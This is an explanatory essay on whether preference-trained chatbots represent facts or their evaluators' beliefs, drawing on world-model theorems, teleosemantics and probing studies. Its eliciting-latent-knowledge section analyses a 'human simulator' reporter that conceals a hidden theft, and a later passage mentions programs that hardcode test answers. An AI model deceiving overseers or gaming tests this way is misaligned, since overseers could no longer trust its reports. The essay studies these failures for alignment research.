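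Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, put no limits on the transition probabilities. To choose the better remedy for a nosebleed, for example, an agent needs to know that leaning forward stops more nosebleeds than tilting back, but not whether leaning forward works 90% of the time or 30%. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probabilities.

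This exception matters because much chat training rewards single replies. If each reply is one action and the evaluator's verdict is the next state, a chatbot could always choose the reply most likely to win approval without containing a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. But it would still need to know which reply that is, and with the nurse as evaluator, that means knowing which answer is right. The chatbot could therefore know a lot of first aid even without such a model.

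The theorem about changing conditions fits single replies better, because it concerns one decision at a time. It assumes that decisions don't affect the environment. A persuasive reply about nosebleeds doesn't change how nosebleeds work, but it breaks this assumption by changing the evaluator's beliefs, which then affect the score. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but they don't prove it. Training on long tasks, such as installing software and getting it to run, is closer to the setting of the theorem about goals with many steps.

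Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided their success rate is always more than half the best possible, and to agents that see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to do well only on average over a set of test goals.

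Nayebi's proof treats each test as a bet between two options. If the right option succeeds 90% of the time and the wrong one 10%, an agent whose success rate is 5% below the best possible can choose wrongly only about 6% of the time. If the options succeed 51% and 49% of the time, an agent that always chooses wrongly is still less than 4% below the best possible rate. A model therefore gains little by telling true answers from false ones if its evaluators approve of the true ones only slightly more often. Nayebi adds that no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

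### When the evaluator is part of the environment

If the evaluator is part of the environment, a model of the environment includes a model of the evaluator. A model of the nurse would cover what she believes, which answers she checks and what she finds. When she checks an answer, predicting her verdict partly requires predicting what the manual contains. The approval-only view's distinction between modelling evaluators and modelling the world therefore holds only for an evaluator who never checks, whose approval a model can predict from her beliefs even when they are false.

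None of this shows that a given chatbot contains a model of its environment, because the theorems apply only to agents that meet a standard of competence across a wide range of conditions or goals. A chatbot that answers familiar questions well but fails on unusual ones may rely on shortcuts, in which case the theorems would guarantee nothing about what it knows.

Failing to meet the standard doesn't prove that an agent lacks knowledge of its environment either. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities from agents that did well on average over long goals.

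The theorems also don't show where an agent's information came from. A chatbot that met the standard could have learned medicine in pre-training, as the two-source view holds.

### The diamond in the vault

A model that has information about the world may still not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. The owners can watch the vault through a camera, but the system's machinery is too complicated for them to operate or understand. A network called the predictor receives the video so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

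To find out what happened to the diamond, the developers add a second output to the network, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter can use everything the predictor has computed. The developers train it on simple cases where people can be confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator checks which point has the diamond. The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

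| What happens | Evaluator's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it and makes the camera show a diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training rewards the reporter for matching the evaluator's answers. The honest reporter and the human simulator both earn full reward when the diamond stays in place or the theft is obvious, but only the human simulator does when the theft is hidden. Developers can remove every case that people would get wrong from the training data, but then the two reporters earn the same reward, so training on that data doesn't favor the honest one.

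Better-informed evaluators help, but a reporter could still earn reward by simulating them. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what happened. Suppose she exploits one of a hundred software flaws. Someone watching the video might not think of that flaw, so a reporter that simulated that viewer would sometimes give the wrong answer and lose reward. But it could instead simulate someone who checks for all hundred flaws. AI assistants would help people catch more, but the reporter could simulate a person with an assistant. It would still miss a theft that relied on physics neither the people nor their assistants understood.

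### Which reporter is easier to learn

When both reporters earn the same reward, the result depends on which one training is more likely to find. The direct translator may be simpler when the predictor is small, because it only needs a way to find each human concept in the predictor's computations, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the human simulator stays the same size. If the predictor represents the vault in terms of atoms or fields, a rule for finding "the diamond" among them could be more complicated than a model of a person.

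Developers could also favour fast reporters. The direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to reason from the video for each question. Rewarding speed would favour the translator if simulating human reasoning were slow, but Christiano and colleagues point out that it may be quick in the cases used for training.

Another idea is to reward reporters for answering before the predictor has finished computing the video. This is meant to favor the translator, which can answer as soon as the predictor has registered the theft. But the simulator can also answer early, because once a robber has tampered with the camera, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe.

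Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations, because the simulator's answers may be inconsistent. Suppose a robber uses the same trick in two almost identical videos, but a small flaw in the picture reveals it in only one. The simulator would report tampering in that video and deny it in the other. A more elaborate simulator might learn to give answers that people would find consistent, but Christiano and colleagues say their argument for this is far from conclusive. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could get around this by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

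Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe a plausible situation in which it fails, even an unlikely one. Their counterexamples show that nothing guarantees an honest reporter, but they don't show that training usually produces a human simulator. They were also fairly hopeful. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and they concluded that it was no longer clear whether the problem contained any fundamental difficulty.

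A comment on *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge (Burns, Ye et al.)* questions whether imperfect grading would favour a dishonest reporter at all. It argues that training strengthens whichever computations were active when the model earned reward, which won't necessarily produce the reporter with the highest possible reward. If the predictor's information about the diamond was easy to use from the start, and using it earned reward in the simple cases, training could strengthen honest reporting even though a human simulator would score slightly higher. This is reason to doubt that simulators are inevitable, but it doesn't show which computations would come first in practice.

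The same question arises for chatbots, where the answer is even less clear. A base model has learned to predict what people write, so it probably has a lot of information about what people believe, which a human simulator could use. But it also learned in human language, which may make translation easier. Christiano and colleagues think language models may mostly use the same concepts as people, but that some of their reasoning may be quite alien. If a chatbot already has a concept close to "stops a nosebleed", a direct translator would need to do little to translate it.

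### Knowing and reporting

A human simulator, which reports only what a person would believe, can give false answers even though the network it belongs to has the right information. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a hidden theft, the predictor has to account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who puts up a fake screen that later rips. A predictor without information about the screen couldn't predict the rip. The human simulator gets its input from these predictions, so it still depends on the predictor's information about the world.

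This reasoning applies only to facts that affect what a model predicts. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge, though they don't define it formally. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact, and this tracking improves the model's predictions. A base model could meet this condition for nosebleeds, because which method works affects the advice in nurses' writing and first-aid manuals. A model that had only learned to please people who tilt their heads back would not predict their approval any better by tracking which method works.

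Training a network to match its evaluators' answers therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers will reflect what it has learned about the world.

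## Are the model's internal states about the world or about what evaluators believe?

An internal state can correlate with a fact without being about it. A chatbot might contain a state that becomes active whenever an answer recommends leaning forward for a nosebleed. That state could be about what stops the bleeding, what nurses believe, or only which words tend to appear together. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that spring is coming, which is about spring coming. The dispute over what a chatbot's states are about mostly concerns teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain a state's content by its history.

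### What history adds to information

Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only for a system that uses it as a sign of fire. Otherwise every effect would represent its causes. Othello-GPT's internal board meets both requirements, because it carries information about the game board and the model uses it as a sign of that board.

These requirements still don't explain how a representation can be wrong. Nerve cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, but they can also respond to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see edges where the page is blank. If the cells represented whatever made them fire, they would represent "an edge or a Kanizsa drawing" and could never be wrong.

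Teleosemantics bases its standard of correctness on biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping kept past animals alive and so explains why hearts still exist. Edge-detecting cells in the visual system likewise have the function of signalling edges because doing so helped past animals. When they fire at a blank part of a page, they fail at that function and misrepresent what is there. Learning within a lifetime can also give a state a function, if it keeps the states that lead to success.

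A state can have a function that it often fails to perform. An animal's predator alarm may go off mostly for rustling leaves and still represent predators, because missing one can be fatal.

### The frog and the speck

A frog snaps at small dark things that move, including a pellet that someone flicks past it. Some state in its visual system triggers the snap. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so the frog's history seems to fit several accounts of what the state represents. If the state represents food, the frog is mistaken about the pellet, but if it represents a small dark moving thing, the frog is right, even though the pellet isn't food.

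Teleosemanticists disagree about what a frog's internal state represents when the frog snaps at a fly. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes Karen Neander's view that similar states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects, because toads whose states fired at such objects were better at catching flies. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, looks instead at the behaviour a signal produces. Some monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. On his analysis, a call is true in the circumstances where the response helps the monkeys survive. By the same analysis, the frog's state represents food, because snapping helps only if the object is edible.

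Preference training has a causal chain of this kind. How nosebleeds work affects what manuals recommend, which affects what an evaluator believes, which affects the answer she picks and so the reward. On the approval-only view, whatever training adds to the model represents what the evaluator believes about nosebleeds, while on the world-representation view it represents how nosebleeds work.

A frog gets no nourishment from swallowing a pellet, however much it looks like a fly, so natural selection favoured frogs that caught actual food. But an evaluator who believes a false answer rewards it as much as a true one. The reasoning that leads us to say the frog's state represents food therefore seems to imply that the chatbot's state represents what evaluators believe. This is an objection that anyone who thinks preference training produces states about the world has to answer.

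### The argument from preference training

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that preference training can make a model's internal states about the world. They kept the selection requirement in the version published in February 2026 and restated the argument in a post on the Brains Blog.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's vectors, which are long lists of numbers, can be about uranium or rainstorms without a person to interpret them. They start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older AI programs. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find that every definition leads to more unknown symbols, and would never reach the things the symbols stand for. Language models compute with vectors, but they seem to have the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière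 don't claim that a model whose vectors are about things would have a mind or understand anything.

Their argument has four premises:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection kept the state because it does.
2. Human text carries information about the world, so a model trained on text can have states that carry it too.
3. Preference training rewards accurate answers.
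4. States that help a model give accurate answers therefore persist through this training because of the information they carry.

They conclude that such states represent the world.

The first premise comes from theories of animal minds. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the best theory for artificial networks may be quite different.

To support the second, they point out that people write about what they have seen and done, and that even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". A model's link to these events is indirect, but most people have never been near enriched uranium either and can still think about it. In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that models differ substantially from animals because they depend completely on other people's words.

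The third premise is harder to defend. Coelho Mollo and Millière follow the philosopher Patrick Butlin's *Sharing our concepts with machines* (2021) in saying that the main question is whether a model's history relates it to the right sorts of things, which here means things outside language. They give a simplified example of DPO in which judges compare pairs of answers and consider only which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Success in this training, they say, depends on whether the text matches the world. They add that helpfulness and harmlessness also depend on the world, since bad advice can hurt people.

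But judges who all believe in tilting the head back for a nosebleed can follow these instructions conscientiously and still reward the wrong answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to subjects where training emphasized accuracy, but that doesn't exclude the nosebleed case, because these judges care about accuracy. The argument needs the stronger condition that the judges' verdicts depend on the facts.

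The fourth premise can hold even if the state arose before preference training. Feathers probably evolved before flight and acquired a new function when they helped animals fly. Likewise, a state that arose in pre-training could acquire the function of tracking facts when preference training preserves it because it tracks them. The argument is therefore compatible with the two-source view's claim that a chatbot's knowledge comes from pre-training. It also allows for mistakes, because when a model makes things up, its states may be failing to perform their function.

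Other philosophers also distinguish between the stages of training. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a base model may represent the world without having beliefs, because pre-training doesn't make truth the standard for its states. Feedback that rewards truthfulness can set that standard, which can turn those states into beliefs. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that pre-training favours probable continuations, while RLHF tends to reject inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate. On this account, the meaning of an answer is one cause of the finished model's behaviour.

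The stages do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't settle whether an internal state represents a fact or an evaluator's belief about it. A nurse who rejects a false answer does so both because it is false and because she believes it is false.

### Could pre-training be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes give a model's internal states content about the world. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe. For example, thousands of sentences could report that it is raining in Paris. A model can predict many of them by tracking whether it is raining there, which takes less capacity than memorizing each sentence. Training to predict text can therefore favour states that track what the text is about.

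Their main example is Othello-GPT, but they expect this kind of content only in limited domains, because ordinary conversation rarely follows rules as strict as a game's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can take on a new task from examples in a prompt, without any change to its parameters. For instance, researchers have given models a few colour names paired with the numbers that screens use to display those colours, then asked for the numbers for other names. The right answers depend on the colours, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the task may briefly give the model's states a function that involves the world.

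If learning to predict text can give a model internal states about the world, a chatbot could have such states before any evaluator sees its answers. Preference training would then matter mainly for whether those states remain about the world. But this argument is weaker for nosebleed treatments than for Othello, because tracking what contributors believe helps a model predict the next word of a home-remedies thread, while information about which treatment works may not help at all.

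### Identical models with different contents

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that what a network's states represent depends on its history, and they accept a strange consequence of this. Suppose someone sets a network's parameters at random and happens to get exactly those of a fully trained chatbot. The two networks would assign identical probabilities to any given answer. On their theory, the chatbot's states could still represent the world, while the copy's would represent nothing. The copy has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures, though even brief further training could begin to give it one.

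In another version, the copy has only gone through pre-training and again has, by luck, the same parameters as the finished chatbot. If their case for pre-training is right, some of the copy's states could represent the world. But they would lack any content that the chatbot's states get from preference training.

Every probe and intervention would give the same result on these networks. So if content depends on history, tests on a finished chatbot cannot by themselves determine the content of its internal states. They can show what information a state carries and whether the chatbot uses it, but researchers would also need to know what the training rewarded. Some readers may think this counts against the theory that content depends on history, since the networks would do exactly the same things despite differing in content.

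### The case for evaluators' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, starts from teleosemantics and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the selection requirement. According to the paper, the activations of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and later training shifts them toward representing the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of outputs.

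The difference from the frog supports this conclusion, because evaluators' beliefs determine the reward directly and facts affect it only through those beliefs. But a reward that depends on someone's belief doesn't always produce a state about that belief. A handler training a dog to find drugs might hide a sample in one of ten boxes and give the dog a treat when it sits by the box she believes contains the sample. Training strengthens a state that carries information about the drug if the dog finds the box by smell, but about the handler if the dog learns to watch her face. Both methods earn the same treats as long as she is right about the box.

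The content of the state therefore depends partly on which information the dog used. A base model may have information both about nosebleeds and about what people believe about nosebleeds, and it is an empirical question whether preference training strengthens the first or the second. The two dogs resemble the direct translator and the human simulator in the diamond vault example.

One objection is that the comparison favors the chatbot too much, because the dog can smell the drug and a chatbot has only text. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolution had selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it explains less about systems selected for producing adequate language. He says a model's history gets its connection to the world from human raters.

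The uranium example is a partial reply, since a person can also borrow a connection to uranium from physicists. But people who learn about uranium from books already have many internal states shaped by direct contact with other things, and a text-only chatbot has no such contact. The example shows that some systems can borrow content, but not whether a system could borrow all of its content.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its text and feedback, who can easily distort those truths. Nothing in principle guarantees that the model continues to represent the world. Teleosemantics doesn't require such a guarantee, though. For example, a child's beliefs about uranium can be false because of unreliable teachers and still be about uranium.

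*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) is more sceptical than the approval-only view. It argues that models are trained to predict text fragments throughout, even when people judge which completion is right, so any implicit beliefs a model has are about statistical patterns among those fragments. That description fits pre-training better than RLHF, in which the model's own answers are scored and there is no existing next word to predict. Coelho Mollo and Millière also distinguish a model's immediate function, producing the next fragment, from what it achieves by doing so. For example, a frog catches food by moving its tongue, but that doesn't make its visual states about its tongue.

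Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model, if we treat it as a scientific model like a climate model, represents a class of appropriate language that its makers have constructed, and not the world directly. This claim is about the whole network as a tool, so particular states inside it could still represent other things.

The 2026 conference paper adds that a system may not need internal states about the world to be competent about it, at least when the competence is understanding. A chatbot that tracked only informed medical opinion would give good first-aid advice for nosebleeds if that opinion was right. Good advice alone would then be poor evidence that a chatbot represents nosebleeds, even if the chatbot deserves credit for understanding them.

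### Can so small a stage of training matter so much?

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that training after pretraining, a "relatively marginal procedure", could determine whether a model's states are about anything. He argues that this training isn't why today's language models are so impressive.

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system is impressive is separate from whether its internal states have content. Simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive outputs without having such states. Preference training might add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard of correctness that involves the world. They also note that later training has become more central to models' capabilities since they first wrote.

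The reply answers the charge of oddness, but another problem is that evaluators' comparisons carry far too little information to select a separate state for every medical fact. They could strengthen a few general states, such as one that separates accurate statements from inaccurate ones, or one that separates the style of a nursing manual from that of a home-remedies thread. If they strengthen the first, preference training might give that state the function of tracking accuracy, but the chatbot's information about nosebleeds would still get whatever content it has from pre-training. If they strengthen the second, the training would have selected a state that tracks a kind of writing, although medical advice would improve in both cases.

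### Three ways to earn a reward

To see what training selects for, suppose a chatbot is trained on 1,000 questions. It might rely on an internal state that tracks the truth, or on one that tracks whatever directly triggers the reward. The table counts the questions on which relying on each state would earn the reward. The numbers of mistakes are invented.

| Source of the reward | Mistakes | State that tracks the truth | Rival state |
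|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators consult a manual | The manual is wrong on 20 questions | 980 | 1,000 (what the manual recommends) |
| Evaluators share false beliefs | They are wrong on 100 questions | 900 | 1,000 (what evaluators believe) |
| A computer runs code against tests | The tests give the wrong verdict on 30 tasks | 970 | 1,000 (what passes the tests) |

A state that tracked what evaluators believe would always get a perfect score, because their beliefs trigger the reward. If a perfect fit with the reward determined what a state is about, no trained system could have a state about anything beyond what triggers its reward. According to teleosemantics, what a state is about depends instead on why the system's actual state earned its rewards.

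When evaluators consult a manual, what they approve of depends largely on the facts. If leaning forward didn't stop nosebleeds, doctors would probably have noticed, the manual would recommend something else, and the nurse would approve of a different answer. An internal state that carries information about which treatments work would therefore succeed mostly because of that information. This is the best case for Coelho Mollo and Millière's view. Training would still push the model slightly toward tracking the manual, because of the 20 questions on which the manual is wrong.

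Evaluators who all believe that tilting the head back treats nosebleeds would approve of that answer whether or not it worked, so the fact that it doesn't work explains none of the reward. A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the chatbot has a general state whose function is to track what works, because being right earned it most of its rewards on other subjects, and that this state misrepresents nosebleeds. But the chatbot gets full reward for the false answer, whereas the frog gets no nourishment from the pellet, so training strengthens the chatbot's mistake. If such false beliefs are common, and the model can easily predict what evaluators believe, there is reason to expect training to favour the state that tracks their beliefs.

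On the other 900 questions, the evaluators might be right about burns only because they repeat what they learned at school. Their approval still depends on the facts indirectly, since medical experience shaped what schools teach, but a new discovery would take years to change their verdicts. A state selected under these evaluators could be about burns or about what people learn at school, and the training rewards would be the same.

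When the reward comes from executing code, nobody's opinion of a particular program affects it, so the model's internal state is probably not about what evaluators believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly argue that when robots learn from whether their actions succeed, training keeps some of their internal states because those states help bring about an outcome in the world.

Tests raise the problem of the chain again. A program that contains the answers for the five lists in a sorting test will pass without being able to sort anything. If the tests are weak, what a model learns might be about passing them. People's beliefs also have an indirect effect, because people choose which tests to write. But a wrong program fails a good test no matter how many people think it is correct, so training on tests is closer to the frog's situation than to that of a chatbot trained on approval.

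But running code isn't preference training, and it connects a model's states to how programs behave, not to other subjects such as nosebleeds. If a chatbot learned from both code tests and human approval, some of its states could be about programs and others about what evaluators accept. A state's content would carry over from one subject to another only if training had selected that state for both.

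### When the true answer and the believed answer are the same

Now suppose the evaluators are right about every training question. A state that tracks the truth and a state that tracks the evaluators' beliefs would both earn all 1,000 rewards, so we can't tell from the rewards which one the training selected for.

Variety among evaluators helps to some extent. If one consults a manual, another asks a doctor and a third remembers a first-aid course, an internal state that tracks the manual will lead to answers the other two reject whenever their sources disagree with the manual. But the rewarded answers are all ones a well-informed person would accept, as well as being correct. Variety therefore rules out that the state represents what a particular manual says, but not that it represents informed opinion.

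Coelho Mollo and Millière think that traditional worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided, because they regard theories of content as scientific explanations. Their view seems reasonable for the frog, whose behaviour we can explain well without choosing between "fly" and "food". It is less satisfying for a chatbot, because "what works" and "what informed people believe" lead to different predictions when informed people are wrong.

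Goldstein and Levinstein survey theories of representation and examine five conditions drawn from them. They argue that language models can satisfy all five, though they consider it an open question whether chatbots have beliefs and desires. When the facts and evaluators' beliefs match, some of these conditions help more than others in determining which of the two an internal state represents.

The first two are that a state carries information about something and that it affects behaviour. If evaluators are always right, a state that carries information about which treatment works also carries information about which treatment they believe works. If changing the state changed the chatbot's advice, that would show that the state affects the advice, but not whether it is about the treatment or about the evaluators' beliefs.

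A structural condition requires relations among internal states to mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which GPT-3 was given grids with labels only for northerly or easterly positions, and could then label southerly and westerly ones. Its states for directions seemed to have the right relations to one another. But many different things can share a structure, so structure alone can't determine content. For example, the facts of first aid and the opinions of well-informed nurses have almost the same structure. Williams holds that a system must also use the correspondence to perform its task, so we still need to know what its task is.

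A further condition is that a state leads to the conclusions that ordinary reasoning would draw from its content. This can help distinguish a state about the world from one about what evaluators believe. Suppose a user shows a chatbot strong evidence that a treatment recommended in every manual fails, and adds that doctors haven't heard about the evidence yet. A state about what works should change, while a state about medical opinion should stay the same. This tests how the chatbot uses the state now. If a state's content depends on its history, the test gives only indirect evidence of that content, though it can suggest which information training strengthened.

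Goldstein and Levinstein's last condition is selection, which they argue training meets because it keeps settings that reduce prediction error, much as evolution keeps traits that help animals survive. They don't think it matters that evolution relies on random mutation while training adjusts parameters in a chosen direction. Their argument supports the claim that training can give internal states functions, but "reducing error" leaves open whether those functions concern nosebleeds or opinions about nosebleeds.

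These conditions also come in degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a robot vacuum might partly satisfy some of them. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post asked how their theory distinguishes a chatbot from an industrial controller, which people also tune until it behaves well. If the theory counts simple controllers as having content, showing that a chatbot has content establishes less than it might seem to.

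Perhaps neither description is exactly right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states could have contents that don't match human concepts, because its training is so unlike a human life. A state might track "an answer that careful readers rarely object to", which includes most true answers and a few popular mistakes. English has no short word for this category, but tracking it could be more useful to a model than tracking what is true or what people believe.

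### Fixing content by use instead of history

On a different kind of theory, a state's content would depend on what the state does once the chatbot is in use. Identical networks doing the same job would then have the same content, even if one got its parameters by luck. Researchers could study the content of a chatbot's states without detailed records of its training.

This approach could also favour content about the world. When a parent follows advice about a nosebleed, the advice succeeds only if the bleeding stops, just as a frog succeeds only if it catches food. An evaluator in training could approve the advice whether or not it would stop the bleeding. If a state guides the chatbot to advice that works, and parents rely on that advice because it works, then the state, in this use, seems to be about treatments.

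But people use the same chatbot for different purposes. A parent wants the bleeding to stop, a student wants the answer an examiner will accept, and a company may want customers to return. On this view, the state would be about treatments when the parent asks and about examiners' opinions when the student asks, even if nothing inside the chatbot differed. A defender could accept this, or could say that the most common use determines what the state is about. But then a chatbot that people used mostly for reassurance would have states about what reassures them.

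A theory that bases meaning on use also has trouble explaining error. If parents are happy with advice to tilt the head back, because most nosebleeds stop anyway, the theory needs some other reason to count the advice as a failure. In teleosemantics, the history of selection provides that reason. A theory based on use would have to appeal to what users are trying to achieve, which would make the meaning of the chatbot's states depend on human purposes. Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to find meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter, so they would probably not accept this solution.

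Tools also make it harder to say what a model's internal states are about. Many AI systems combine a language model with search, memory and the ability to run code, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has the content. If a chatbot looks up a first-aid manual before it answers, its advice may match what works only because of the search. The model's internal state could be about the text it has just retrieved.

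## What happens to a model's knowledge when it is trained on preferences?

Comparing a chatbot with its base model gives researchers direct evidence of where the chatbot's internal states came from. A state that appears only in the chatbot must come from a later stage of training. But for many chatbots, researchers can get only the base model and the final model, so a difference between the two could come from either instruction tuning or preference training.

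### Places, dates and truth in base models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They gave the models place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's coordinates from the activations. They did the same for the dates of historical figures, creative works and news headlines.

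A place name can reveal where the place is, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore measured how well a program could predict a place's coordinates from the spelling of its name alone. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between those scores and 1, so the models have a lot of geographical information that isn't in the names.

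The New York City results don't show whether the models represent a map of the city or the probes rely on borough names and street numbers in the text. Spelling alone scored 0.33. The probe scored 0.36 on the largest model, a difference within the margin of error, and 0.22 on the smallest. The evidence on dates is mixed. The probes closed at least 75% of the gap for creative works, but only 21% for headlines in the smallest model.

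In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple statements, such as that a city is in a certain country or that a Spanish word has a certain meaning. To find a truth direction, they subtracted a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. A probe can then classify a new statement by how far its activation lies along that direction. They concluded that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of such statements linearly.

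The best evidence comes from training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another, because clues in the wording rarely carry over from one kind to the other. The table gives the accuracy of Marks and Tegmark's probes on Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, next to the accuracy *How High Is 0.6?* obtained from the wording alone. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

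| Training statements | Test statements | Wording alone | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Spanish translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

A probe trained on comparisons of numbers could tell correct translations from incorrect ones, which is hard to explain unless the model's activations represent something like truth in both cases. But probes trained on only one form of statement did badly on its opposite. In the 13B model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements misclassified 93% of "smaller than" statements. It may have learned to detect whether the bigger number came first, which makes a "larger than" statement true but a "smaller than"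 statement false. Later work cited in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that truth takes up two dimensions of a model's activations, not one.

These statements are also uncontroversial, so a direction that tracked what informed people accept would pass the same tests as one that tracked truth.

### Reading information out of a model

As with Othello-GPT, a probe shows only that information is available in the activations. Researchers have to edit the activations to find out whether the model uses that information, and a positive result applies only to the task they tested. For example, if an edit changes whether a model labels a statement true or false, the model uses the information to label statements, but it might not use it when replying to a worried parent.

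A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may represent the information in a form the probe can't detect, as happened with the first linear probes on Othello-GPT. If a probe trained on the base model stopped working on the chatbot, the chatbot might have lost the information or only represent it differently.

### The same facts before and after

Du and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of this kind, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each base model with the developer's finished chat model, called Instruct, and with a version that had only been instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned versions came from other groups, which used their own data, so comparing them with the Instruct models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The Instruct models are still informative, because anything from the base model that is present in them must have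 survived all later training or been restored by the end.

They first looked for where each model stores facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether it was true. They then replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and measured how far the answer moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and every position in the sentence to map where a replacement affected the answer.

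Replacements mattered at the city, the country and the last position before the answer. On seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama's base and Instruct models had correlations between 0.98 and 1.00, though the scoring set the lower half of the range to zero, which could have hidden small differences. The correlation was also almost 1 for the one set of facts taken from the instruction-tuning data. But that set's examples include the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, which the base model had surely already learned, so the result doesn't show where a model would store a fact it first learned in later training.

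Du and colleagues also moved activations between models. Those from the base model almost always worked in the later models, but those from the later models often failed in the base model. The researchers concluded that later training keeps the old representations of facts and also develops new ones. The new ones might contain information that the base model lacked, or the same information in a form that the base model's later layers can't use.

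For truth, they calculated a direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. This table shows the accuracy for Llama:

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
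| Element symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe did, and sometimes better. So a truth direction existed both before and after the model was trained to please evaluators. This is good evidence for the two-source view, at least for simple facts.

The result for cities could give the world-representation view some support. The same base probe was about 81% accurate on the base model and 96% accurate on the Instruct model, so later training seems to have separated true and false statements more clearly along an existing direction. But the gain in Mistral was only about two points, and Llama's scores for inventors and animals fell slightly. The comparison also can't show whether preference training or instruction tuning was responsible.

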